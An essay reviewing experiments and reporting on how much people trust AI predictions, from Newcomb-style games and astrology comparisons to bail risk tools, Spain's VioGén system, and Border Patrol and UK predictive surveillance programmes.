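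People who gave up the dollar and people who kept it held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The difference was not statistically significant among those who had chatted with the AI or those who hadn't, although it came fairly close among those who hadn't (p = 0.08). This is some evidence that the average of 62 percent doesn't conceal a group who put the accuracy above two thirds and acted on that belief.

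These two facts suggest that overestimating AI's accuracy isn't enough to explain the behaviour. People who kept the dollar made about the same overestimate as people who gave it up. Overestimation may still be necessary, since the AI label raised both the estimates and the share of people who gave up the dollar. The studies varied only the label, so they can't show whether it is. Telling one group that the predictor was right 55 percent of the time and another that it was right 90 percent of the time would test this more directly.

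Naito and Shirado suggest that a second factor matters, which they call *internal coherence*, the extent to which people expect to do what they anticipate doing. Someone might believe that the AI has foreseen their intention but still think they can act differently at the last moment, in which case they should take both boxes. Someone who sees intention and action as inseparable will treat their action as evidence of what the AI predicted.

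To test this, the researchers fitted a model in which people use a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but the probability that it was higher with the AI was only 83 percent. The mixed model scored 713 and a purely causal one 729, where a lower score means a better fit. A much cruder model that assigned each group its observed rate would score about 670. So the label had a large effect that neither the participants' stated beliefs nor the proposed mixture of reasoning captures.

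Some participants were trying to outwit the AI. Of the six comments that Naito and Shirado quote from people who took only Box B, three describe doing the opposite of what they thought the AI had predicted. One participant knew they were risk-averse, assumed the AI had noticed, and therefore avoided the safe option of taking both boxes. But if the AI had predicted that choice, Box B was empty and the participant would get nothing. People may therefore give up the dollar out of defiance or confusion as well as faith in the AI.

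People who gave up the dollar tended to score higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, so giving it up doesn't seem to be a sign of knowing little about AI. They also tended to be more willing to take risks. Their attitudes to AI and their beliefs about free will made no detectable difference. Their choice wasn't automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, because participants chose without seeing any output.

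### Belief in AI and belief in astrology

People may be more impressed by a prediction they can read. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, asked 238 people for the time and place of their birth, gave them a short personality test and had them play a simulated investment game. Each person then read three predictions about how they would invest, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI's analysis. All were generic statements that the researchers had prepared in advance. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

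Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7. In the statistical model, the reference group (women with a bachelor's degree) rated the AI's favourable predictions 5.1 for validity. Personality predictions scored about the same, and astrological ones scored 0.66 lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but the ratings depended heavily on whether the predictions were favourable. Unfavourable ones scored 1.19 lower, which puts the AI's at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. People also rated the predictions lower for reliability and usefulness than for validity.

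People who believed the AI's predictions often believed astrology too. With other traits held constant, people who rated astrology one point higher tended to rate AI 0.31 points higher. Belief in the paranormal also predicted belief in the AI. Scores for paranormal belief ranged from 15 to 95, and people who scored 20 points higher tended to rate the AI's predictions about 0.4 points more valid. Neither an analytical thinking style nor familiarity with the source of the prediction had a clear effect. Older and more conscientious people were more sceptical of all three sources.

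Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", belief in a scientific-looking source for unscientific reasons. They suggest that the *Barnum effect*, people's tendency to see vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, may contribute. Each participant judged all three predictions on the same scales, so part of the correlation may simply come from some people giving high ratings to everything. The researchers acknowledge that surveys like this can create such patterns.

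The study is fairly good evidence that people will accept a flattering forecast about themselves without asking how it was made. It doesn't show that AI is especially convincing, because a personality test was just as convincing. Agreeing with a statement also requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up a dollar.

### Streaks and useless advice

Outside such experiments, people can often see whether a forecaster has been right before. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how people interpret such a record. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They told one group that the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, another that they came from human forecasters, and a third that they came from rolls of a die.

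After a mostly successful record, about 80 percent of people counted on another success from the AI or the human. After a mostly unsuccessful one, slightly more than 20 percent did. For the die, the figures were about 65 and 40 percent. People reacted slightly less to the AI's record than to the human's, though one of the two statistical tests found no significant difference. When the successes came late in the sequence, people tended to expect the die to fail next, but they hardly did so for the AI or the human.

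People thus treated the AI as having skill, much as they did a person. That can be reasonable, since a forecaster who has been right six times out of eight may well be good. But the die's record was informative too, because a roll counted as a success if it beat a threshold that participants didn't know but knew stayed the same throughout a sequence. If every threshold from one to six were equally likely, six successes out of eight would make the chance of another about 70 percent. Whether a share will rise or fall the next day is notoriously hard to predict, yet people drew stronger conclusions from a record of such forecasts than from the die's record.

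Before a final round, participants could choose between an AI's record and a human's. About 82 percent of those who had previously seen only the die or only human forecasters chose the AI, compared with only about 57 percent of those who had already seen the AI's record. All the records were identical, so the AI's performance can't explain the difference. Some people may have wanted to try the other source. The strong preference among people who hadn't seen the AI's record suggests that the AI benefited from its reputation, at least for predicting share prices.

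A forecaster with no skill can also build up an impressive record. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) had 750 students in Singapore bet on five coin tosses, nearly always using the students' own coins. Before each toss, students could pay 10 of their 300 points, worth 20 Singapore cents, to open an envelope containing a prediction. In each round, the researchers put "heads" in half the envelopes and "tails" in the rest. Half the students were therefore bound to have a correct prediction in the first round, about a quarter would have two in a row, and so on. After four rounds, 44 students had seen only correct predictions.

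The researchers explained this method to some of the students before they started. They also had some students pay the experimenters for the prediction and others donate to charity to get it.

| Share who paid or donated for the next prediction | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, method not explained | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Paying, method explained | 12% | 16% |
| Donating, method not explained | 68.4% | 90% |
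| Donating, method explained | 31.6% | 45.5% |

The last column is based on only about 11 students per row, so its figures are very imprecise. Still, some students paid for predictions even though all of them knew that a coin toss is random. Fewer paid when they saw how the researchers had produced the predictions. In an earlier version of the experiment, students' scores on a statistics test made no difference to whether they paid.

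The donors' motives are harder to interpret. Powdthavee and colleagues think some people hoped that a good deed would keep their luck going, even when they knew the predictions were arbitrary. Others may just have liked giving to charity. But students who had paid or donated bet 27 to 40 percent more in the last three rounds, which suggests that many took the predictions seriously. This superstition cost them nothing beyond the fee, because heads and tails were equally good bets.

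Nobody attributed these predictions to AI, but the arithmetic applies to any source with a large audience. If an app sent 16,000 people four yes-or-no forecasts, telling half of them yes and half no each time, about 1,000 people would see it get all four right.

### Predictions that change the outcome

People can react to predictions about themselves. A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called *performative*.

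Suppose a forecaster announces that the chance of some event is r, and let F(r) be the actual chance once people have responded. The announced forecast is accurate only if

F(r) = r

For a coin toss, F is the same whatever the forecaster says. If F rises with r, the prediction is at least partly *self-fulfilling*. For example, a lender might charge more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. If F(r) = 0.10 + 0.5r, then 10 percent of borrowers would default when the lender expected none to, and a forecast of 20 percent would produce a default rate of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 20 percent. The forecast would match the lender's records exactly, even though it caused half the defaults.

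If F falls as r rises, the prediction is *self-defeating*. A school might give more help to students it expects to drop out, so that F(r) = 0.40 − 0.6r. A forecast of 40 percent then leads to a dropout rate of 0.40 − 0.24 = 16 percent. The forecast looks far too high, but 40 percent would have dropped out without the extra help.

The extreme case is a person who always does the opposite of any prediction she hears. If someone tells her she will order tea, she orders coffee, and if they say coffee, she orders tea. No prediction announced to her can be right, but that doesn't make her unpredictable, because someone who knows her well could still write down the correct answer and keep it in a sealed envelope. In Newcomb's problem the prediction stays hidden, so she can't respond by doing the opposite.

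Naito and Shirado's Study 4 comes closer to the lender's case. They had 201 people play five rounds against an AI and showed them its prediction after each choice. The AI always predicted that about half the participants would take only Box B and that the rest would take both boxes. Across both groups, its accuracy rose from 50.7 percent in the first round to 59.2 percent in the last, even though its predictions never changed.

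The increase came from the people the AI always expected to take both boxes. They found Box B empty every time, and more and more of them switched to taking both, as the AI had predicted. The prediction was self-fulfilling in the formal sense, but this doesn't require any faith in AI, because anyone who keeps finding a box empty has a good reason to stop relying on it.

In the last round, 30.6 percent of this group still took only Box B, twice the share who did so with the random device in Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the effect can survive repeated failures by the AI. The evidence is weak because the comparison group came from another study and had chosen only once. Many people in the multi-round group also hadn't seen the AI fail repeatedly, since it was right whenever they took both boxes.

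For the other group, Box B always held $3, so they could have had $4 in every round by taking both boxes. But the share taking only Box B stayed about the same throughout. Those who took only Box B saw the AI's prediction come true and collected $3 each time, so their experience gave them no reason to doubt that the AI knew what they would do.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent on average, but estimates in the two groups moved in opposite directions. They rose by about one point per round among people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, and fell by slightly more than one point per round in the other group, so people did learn from the AI's record, though slowly.

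The best evidence on defiance comes from an experiment with a real AI prediction, reported in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) gave 754 people 200 points (£2) each and asked how much they would share with a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each person's age, education and similar facts to predict whether they would share at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Some participants saw their prediction before deciding.

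The researchers expected people to move away from the prediction, and wrote down why. A person chooses an amount x to maximise

u(x) − αx + v(P)

Here u(x) is the satisfaction of giving, αx is its cost, and v(P) is the pleasure of believing, with strength P, that one acts freely. Without a forecast, P doesn't depend on the choice, and the person picks the amount they like best. Suppose a forecast names that amount. Giving it would suggest to the person that they are predictable, which lowers P, while giving a different amount would raise P. The person therefore gives an amount they like slightly less in order to feel free, and a forecast that would have been correct if they hadn't heard it turns out wrong.

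The results only partly fit the model. People who saw a prediction were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, but they gave less on average, 31.5 percent of their points compared with 35.8 percent among people who received no prediction. The model explains why people might move away from a forecast but not why they would give less. Some may also have taken the predicted range as a sign that a smaller gift was normal. In an exploratory analysis, seeing a prediction led people to give less than their predicted range if they scored high on a questionnaire about resisting restrictions on their freedom.

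The researchers told another group that a human expert had found the AI tool unhelpful and had decided not to show them its prediction. This group gave about 29 percent, a drop at least as large as among people who saw a prediction. They can't have been defying a specific prediction, because they never learned what it was.

The participants who did see a forecast had little reason to think that the AI knew what they would do. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, and Gorny and colleagues told them this was 85.1 percent better than a random guess. But about 70 percent of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been right more often.

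## Whether officials follow AI judgments too readily

Unlike people reading forecasts about themselves, a judge or police officer reading a forecast about a stranger doesn't know what that person intends to do. If the forecast is wrong, the stranger suffers most of the harm. The usual fear is automation bias, where officials follow a score even when other evidence contradicts it. They could then rely on a weak score in cases that the law leaves to their own judgment.

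### Too much reliance and too little

In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) defines over-reliance as following AI despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it works. Judging whether someone trusts a machine too much therefore requires knowing how accurate the person and the machine each are, not just how often the person follows the machine.

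Suppose an officer and a program both predict whether each of 100 people will reoffend. The officer alone would get 54 right and the program 66. They disagree about 40 people, and since the answer is yes or no, the program is right about 26 of them and the officer about the other 14. If she ignores the program, she gets 12 fewer right than if she always followed it, so she relies on it too little. If their scores were reversed and she always followed the program, she would get 12 fewer right than on her own, so she would be relying on it too much.

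She could do better with the AI than either would alone. In the first example, she would get 80 right if she overruled the AI only in the 14 disagreements where she was right. This is the main hope behind leaving the final decision to a person, but she has to know when she is right, which is harder than being right fairly often.

### Aversion and appreciation

People may favour an algorithm at first and then lose faith in it after a few mistakes, which could reconcile two well-known findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes (*algorithm aversion*). MIT's *How we really judge AI* adds that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's (*algorithm appreciation*).

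*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. MIT Sloan gives as examples forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, while in all other cases they preferred humans by 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of AI would be higher than a random rating of a human about 58 percent of the time when both conditions held and 36 percent of the time otherwise.

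Bail and hiring decisions seem to call for attention to the individual, so this finding suggests that people would lean against AI there. But a preference for or against AI can be mistaken. The analysis used how capable people thought AI was, which may differ from how capable it is.

### When the advice arrives

People also treat the same advice differently depending on when they get it. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) used clips from a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging more than £13,000. Nearly all say beforehand that they will split, but 46 percent steal. Viewers predicted who would steal barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. An algorithm that used contestants' faces, voices and words, along with facts such as their age and the size of the prize, reached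 0.71.

In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips each. For two groups, the researchers flagged four clips in which the algorithm rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three of the four flags were right, though participants didn't know this. One group saw each flag before the clip and the other saw it afterwards. The last column of the table averages the two kinds of flag.

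| When participants saw the flags | Predicted chance of stealing, "very low" flag | Predicted chance of stealing, "very high" flag | Correct guesses on these clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52% |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 64% |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 55% |

Both groups with flags had the same information, but flags changed people's predictions far more when people saw them before the clip. People who watched the clip first were more confident in their own ability and more often said they had relied on their own judgment. Neither group relied on the flags enough, since anyone who followed every flag would have been right 75 percent of the time. Participants thought the flags were right only about 60 percent of the time, which was a reasonable guess because they had no evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

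Risk scores have had little effect in court, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest this might be because judges often know the case before they see the score.

### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A risk tool recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants and releasing the rest. The judges overruled it in 54 percent of the cases where it recommended detention and in 12 percent of the others, or 18 percent overall.

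To test whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, much as the New York bail study had. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and for nearly 70 percent of them, overrides were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent.

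The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the facts in the risk score in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage seems to have come from information the tool didn't use. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

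A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA, the pretrial checklist discussed earlier. Seeing it made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, but the judge still disagreed in roughly 30 percent of cases and did not make significantly more accurate decisions. Always following the PSA would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again, without clearly reducing the number who were released and then arrested again.

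These two results can both be correct. Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate tests only how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on how much risk justifies cash bail. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still recommend cash bail too often. The Wisconsin figures are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

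Neither study found judges deferring to the machine. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research, most of it American, and concluded that risk tools have had modest effects at most and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. In one study they cite, the recommendations became less influential over time. They also describe a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and co-workers, in which risk tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

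### Police who seldom do

Spanish police overrule their software much less often. Since 2007 they have used a system called VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer questions the woman and enters her answers, and the software gives a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Police are trained to overrule the level when the evidence calls for it. But they accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the same figure from a 2014 source, so it may be out of date.

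Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are handing their judgment over to the system. It also cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload rises. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, also blames *anchoring*, in which people use the first value they see as the reference point for everything that follows.

These explanations are plausible, but a 95 percent acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance. Officers enter the information that produces the score, so it may already reflect some of their own impressions. The score has some predictive value. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 from a 2017 study by the system's own developers. If officers would assess the women's risk less accurately without the score, they should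 accept it nearly every time.

The killings don't settle the question either. By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that the system had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this figure as 55 out of 247, which makes the share look much smaller than it was.

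But a low-risk group can include most of the victims simply because it is large. Suppose the system rates 90,000 women as low risk, of whom 1 in 10,000 is killed, and 10,000 women as higher risk, of whom 7 in 10,000 are killed. Then 9 of the 16 victims, or 56 percent, had a low rating, the same share as in the judicial review, even though the higher-risk women were seven times as likely to be killed. Police protection, like probation supervision, may also have made some correct warnings look like false alarms.

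A better reason to worry is that officers may misread the ratings. About 14 percent of the women rated "low" risk reported being harmed again, as did 8 percent of those rated "negligible". Even if the system ranks women correctly, an officer who sees "low" may not realise that about one in seven women with that rating reported further harm. Researchers could measure over-reliance directly by having officers record their own rating before they see the score, then checking which was right when the two differed.

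Individual cases are hard to learn from. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who wanted to change her locks. Three weeks later, her former partner allegedly used his key to enter her home, and she died in a fire there. The key looks decisive in hindsight, but an officer assessing many frightened women would have had to know beforehand which of them faced that danger.

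The Spanish government overhauled the system in 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the new version drops the "no risk" category, requires officers to collect more information about each woman's circumstances and adds personal protection plans. Each risk level still triggers mandatory protection measures (*Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén*, 2026), so a mistaken rating still affects the protection a woman receives. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government called for a review because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to show whether the new version works better.

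### Whether explanations help

If officials can't tell when a system is wrong, explaining its reasoning might help them. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose where to send a patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and others saw one in text, pictures or both.

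No format made participants better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust (an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other formats), but they didn't make better decisions. Half the officers said they followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation, but 12 of the lay participants said they just accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

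The researchers set up the rounds so that the AI was right in four and the notes were right in five. The officers chose correctly about four times on average and the lay participants about three, so the lay participants would have done better by always following the AI or always following the notes. However, there were only about three officers per format, and participants didn't learn whether they had been right until the end. The study shows that an explanation can increase trust without improving judgment, but it is weak evidence about how explanations affect officers who use a real system and know its track record.

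### Hiring, medicine and language models

In hiring, too, the usual problem seems to be that people ignore good advice. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Dargnies and co-workers (2026) in which managers often refused to delegate hiring decisions to a more accurate algorithm because they overestimated their own ability. Explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics didn't change their minds, but showing them their own mistakes made them delegate more. Awuah and co-workers (2026) found that full automation screened teachers in Ghana better than human evaluators with AI advice did, because the evaluators ignored the advice and graded in their own way.

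Doctors can also fail to benefit from good predictions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and co-workers in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the facts used in the PSA and asked it whether to impose cash bail. The model was harsher than the judge and would have imposed unnecessary bail on substantially more people. It was old by late 2026 and had only a few facts about each person, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full case file.

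In hiring, Xu and co-workers (2025) found that language models may favour résumés that resemble their own writing. An applicant who used the same model as the employer could gain an advantage unrelated to the job, and a recruiter who saw only the final ranking could not detect it. Neither study measured how readily people follow a language model's judgment, but both show errors that a person would need to catch.

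### A human who must approve each decision

The common remedy is to require a person to approve each decision. Sanz Gallardo notes that the EU's AI Act requires meaningful human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in justice and security, though a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for such systems until at least December 2027.

Irlenbusch concludes that reviewers can correct a machine's errors only if they have relevant information that it lacks, a reason to use that information and the authority to challenge the result. They also need enough time to look at each case.

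Even then, reviewers can make decisions less accurate. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a program gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. A reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes but also reverses 45 of its correct decisions. That leaves 885 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the program would have made alone, even though the reviewer approved 95 percent of the program's correct decisions.

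Human approval has had very different effects. In Spain, officers change only 5 percent of scores, so their review can't achieve much even if every change is right. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made outcomes worse by overruling the algorithm, while a few made them better. In Wisconsin, the judge's freedom to disagree spared some people unnecessary bail. Irlenbusch also describes an experiment by Wang and co-workers (2026) in which people improved loan decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice.

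Reviewers might anchor less on the AI's judgment if they were asked to write down their own first. But the game-show experiment suggests they would then also pay less attention to good advice. It may be more useful to record every override and tell reviewers how their decisions turned out, since managers relied more on a better algorithm once they had seen their own errors. This is harder in bail and domestic violence cases, where nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision.

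### When trust exceeds accuracy and when it falls short

Officials also have reasons to follow a machine's advice that are unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. For example, judges who would otherwise have been lenient with 50 of 100 borderline defendants would be lenient with 65 to 70. Albright thinks the recommendation may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the same bank, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

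Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. Presumably the judges followed the algorithm more often because releasing someone it had marked as dangerous had become riskier for them, not because they trusted it more.

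Fear of blame can also make people reject a machine's advice. Irlenbusch cites Allen and Choudhury (2022), who found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt responsible for the consequences of taking bad advice.

Officials are therefore most likely to trust a score too much when they are short of time, see it before forming their own view and can use it to defend their decision. Spanish police seem to work under several of these conditions, although their acceptance rate alone can't show how often they would have been right to disagree. People are more likely to trust a score too little when they are experienced, form their own view first and seldom learn about their mistakes, as is the case for many judges and hiring managers. The studies that directly compared people's decisions with an algorithm's found too little reliance more often than too much, but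 most of them involved judges, managers or volunteers rather than overworked police officers.

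## Whether belief in prediction explains surveillance

The judges and police officers in these studies read scores from systems their employers had chosen. If exaggerated belief in AI drives surveillance, the evidence should therefore be in how organisations buy such systems, test them and respond to the results. Organisations may overestimate how accurate the predictions are, find them better than human judgment, or want the systems for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

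### Suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers to find journeys it considers suspicious. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, revealed how the programme works. It drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of court and government documents.

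1. Cameras along the roads, many of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph passing vehicles. Software reads each licence plate and records where the vehicle was.
2. An algorithm looks for departures from normal "patterns of life", such as a quick trip to the border region or a route that seems to avoid checkpoints, and flags them for a person to inspect.
3. Federal agents may then ask local police to stop the vehicle.
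4. An officer finds a minor offence to justify the stop, such as an air freshener that blocks the view, and questions the driver. A search often follows.

The Border Patrol decides for itself what counts as suspicious, and Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route. According to the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, the phrase "patterns of life" goes back to aerial surveillance in the Iraq war, when American forces were looking for people who planted roadside bombs.

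In 2022, Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and driven to a business meeting with a colleague. A deputy accused him of drifting out of his lane, but dashcam footage later showed that he hadn't, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Officers held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. In another Texas case, police arrested a delivery driver carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually stopped trying to seize the money, but the employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

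The software uses a vehicle's journey to guess whether it is being used to smuggle drugs or people now. Officials call this "predictive intelligence", but it is a different task from forecasting how someone's life will turn out, so low scores for predicting school grades or evictions don't show that the software fails.

The agency has published no hit rate, and the informal figures conflict. A former agent in California said that 85 percent of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who found nothing in Schott's truck said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to describe most of the department's searches, which would include many unrelated to the algorithm.

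A rough calculation shows how different these claims are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 vehicles on a road carries contraband. For 85 percent of the flagged vehicles to contain some, a smuggler would have to be nearly 5,700 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged:

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 999 ≈ 5,660

Travel patterns alone are unlikely to separate people that sharply. An experienced agent who picks the best few flags might do much better than the algorithm, so he could be giving an honest figure that is weak evidence of how well the software works. A 10 percent hit rate would require a ratio of only 111 and would be 100 times better than stopping vehicles at random, though nine out of ten drivers stopped would be innocent.

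The missing hit rate doesn't show that the true rate is low. Even an agency with an excellent system would have a reason for secrecy, because smugglers who learned which journeys attract attention could change their routes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, argued against releasing records in Texas partly because they would help people "avoid detection". But publishing the share of searches that find something would not reveal which routes the algorithm flags.

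### Financial records

The Border Patrol also flags people by how they use money. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* identified units that study financial activity and other data, then have local police stop people who aren't suspected of a particular crime. The agency calls these units Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that they operate in at least two of CBP's 20 sectors, one on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border.

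Reporters have described only one stop in detail, in Montana. An analyst reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" to the state highway patrol, which stopped the driver, officially for an obstructed licence plate. Police charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. He had cannabis products from his job at a licensed farm in California and was taking them home to Wisconsin, according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*.

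The Border Patrol could reasonably count this as a hit, since the analyst suspected drugs and officers found some. But the analyst had also looked at the man's arrests and criminal history, which might have been enough to single him out without financial data. It is also unclear whether a programme meant to catch traffickers should count an employee of a licensed farm as a success. To interpret a published hit rate, readers would need a definition of a hit and the rate achieved using criminal records alone.

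CBP declined to say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. It said it follows the law and its own privacy rules, and that disclosing its methods could endanger operations and agents. It had also said it uses the plate readers for "clearly defined security purposes" but would not go into detail.

Officers often leave the federal tip out of the official reason for a stop. In this practice, called *parallel construction*, investigators with a lead from a secret source create a second, ordinary explanation for how the case began. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its hidden cameras were. Parallel construction makes it hard for defendants to challenge a flag and for outsiders to calculate a hit rate from police reports. The cases that become public are also a poor sample, because drivers who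 are delayed for an hour and let go seldom sue, and drivers caught with drugs may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

### Why the Border Patrol might want the system anyway

A former official compared the programme to a more sophisticated version of what agents have always done when they form hunches about suspicious vehicles and find a legal reason to stop them. If the agency sees it that way, the right test is whether the algorithm's flags are more accurate than agents' hunches. The agency has not published such a comparison, though it may have made one.

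There is better evidence that the system is useful to its operators even if its predictions are inaccurate. CBP said in its 2024 budget request that the system checks plates against "hot lists" and looks for suspicious travel patterns. A camera that finds a stolen car or a wanted person's truck may be worth buying even if the pattern-finding software is useless. Private companies also sell prediction as an add-on to equipment police already have. Flock, which runs a national network of plate readers, had apparently begun analysing driving patterns by July 2025, according to Stanley (2025) of the ACLU.

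Local police have a financial reason to take part, whether or not they believe the algorithm works. A federal grant programme called Operation Stonegarden pays for their plate readers and overtime. It gave out $342 million over four years, and Congress has allocated $450 million for the next four. The Border Patrol has expanded its work inside the country while border crossings have fallen to historic lows, which freed agents for other duties. This expansion is consistent with an organisation looking for new uses for its staff and equipment, but also with one that believed its system worked and now had the agents to use it.

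Congress could find out more about the programme, and OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency for details. The most useful details would be the number of flags, stops, searches and finds, and whether anyone inside the agency asked for those numbers before it expanded the programme.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

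The UK Ministry of Justice tested its models and published the results. Its "homicide prediction project" became public in April 2025, after Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, obtained documents through freedom of information requests. By then the ministry had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers*.

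In an earlier answer, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the Ministry of Justice said it wanted to know whether newer techniques could beat its existing predictors, which use logistic regression, and whether local police data would help. The people in the study all had convictions, and the ministry said the work would not affect how the justice system treated them.

Statewatch's documents make the project look broader. Under the ministry's agreement with Greater Manchester Police, the force was to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The data covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". The ministry had said it was acquiring police data only on people in its study. That can be consistent with the agreement, since someone with a conviction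 may also appear in police files as a victim. But 500,000 is more than the number of people in the whole study, so the agreement at least allowed more sharing than the stated purpose seems to require.

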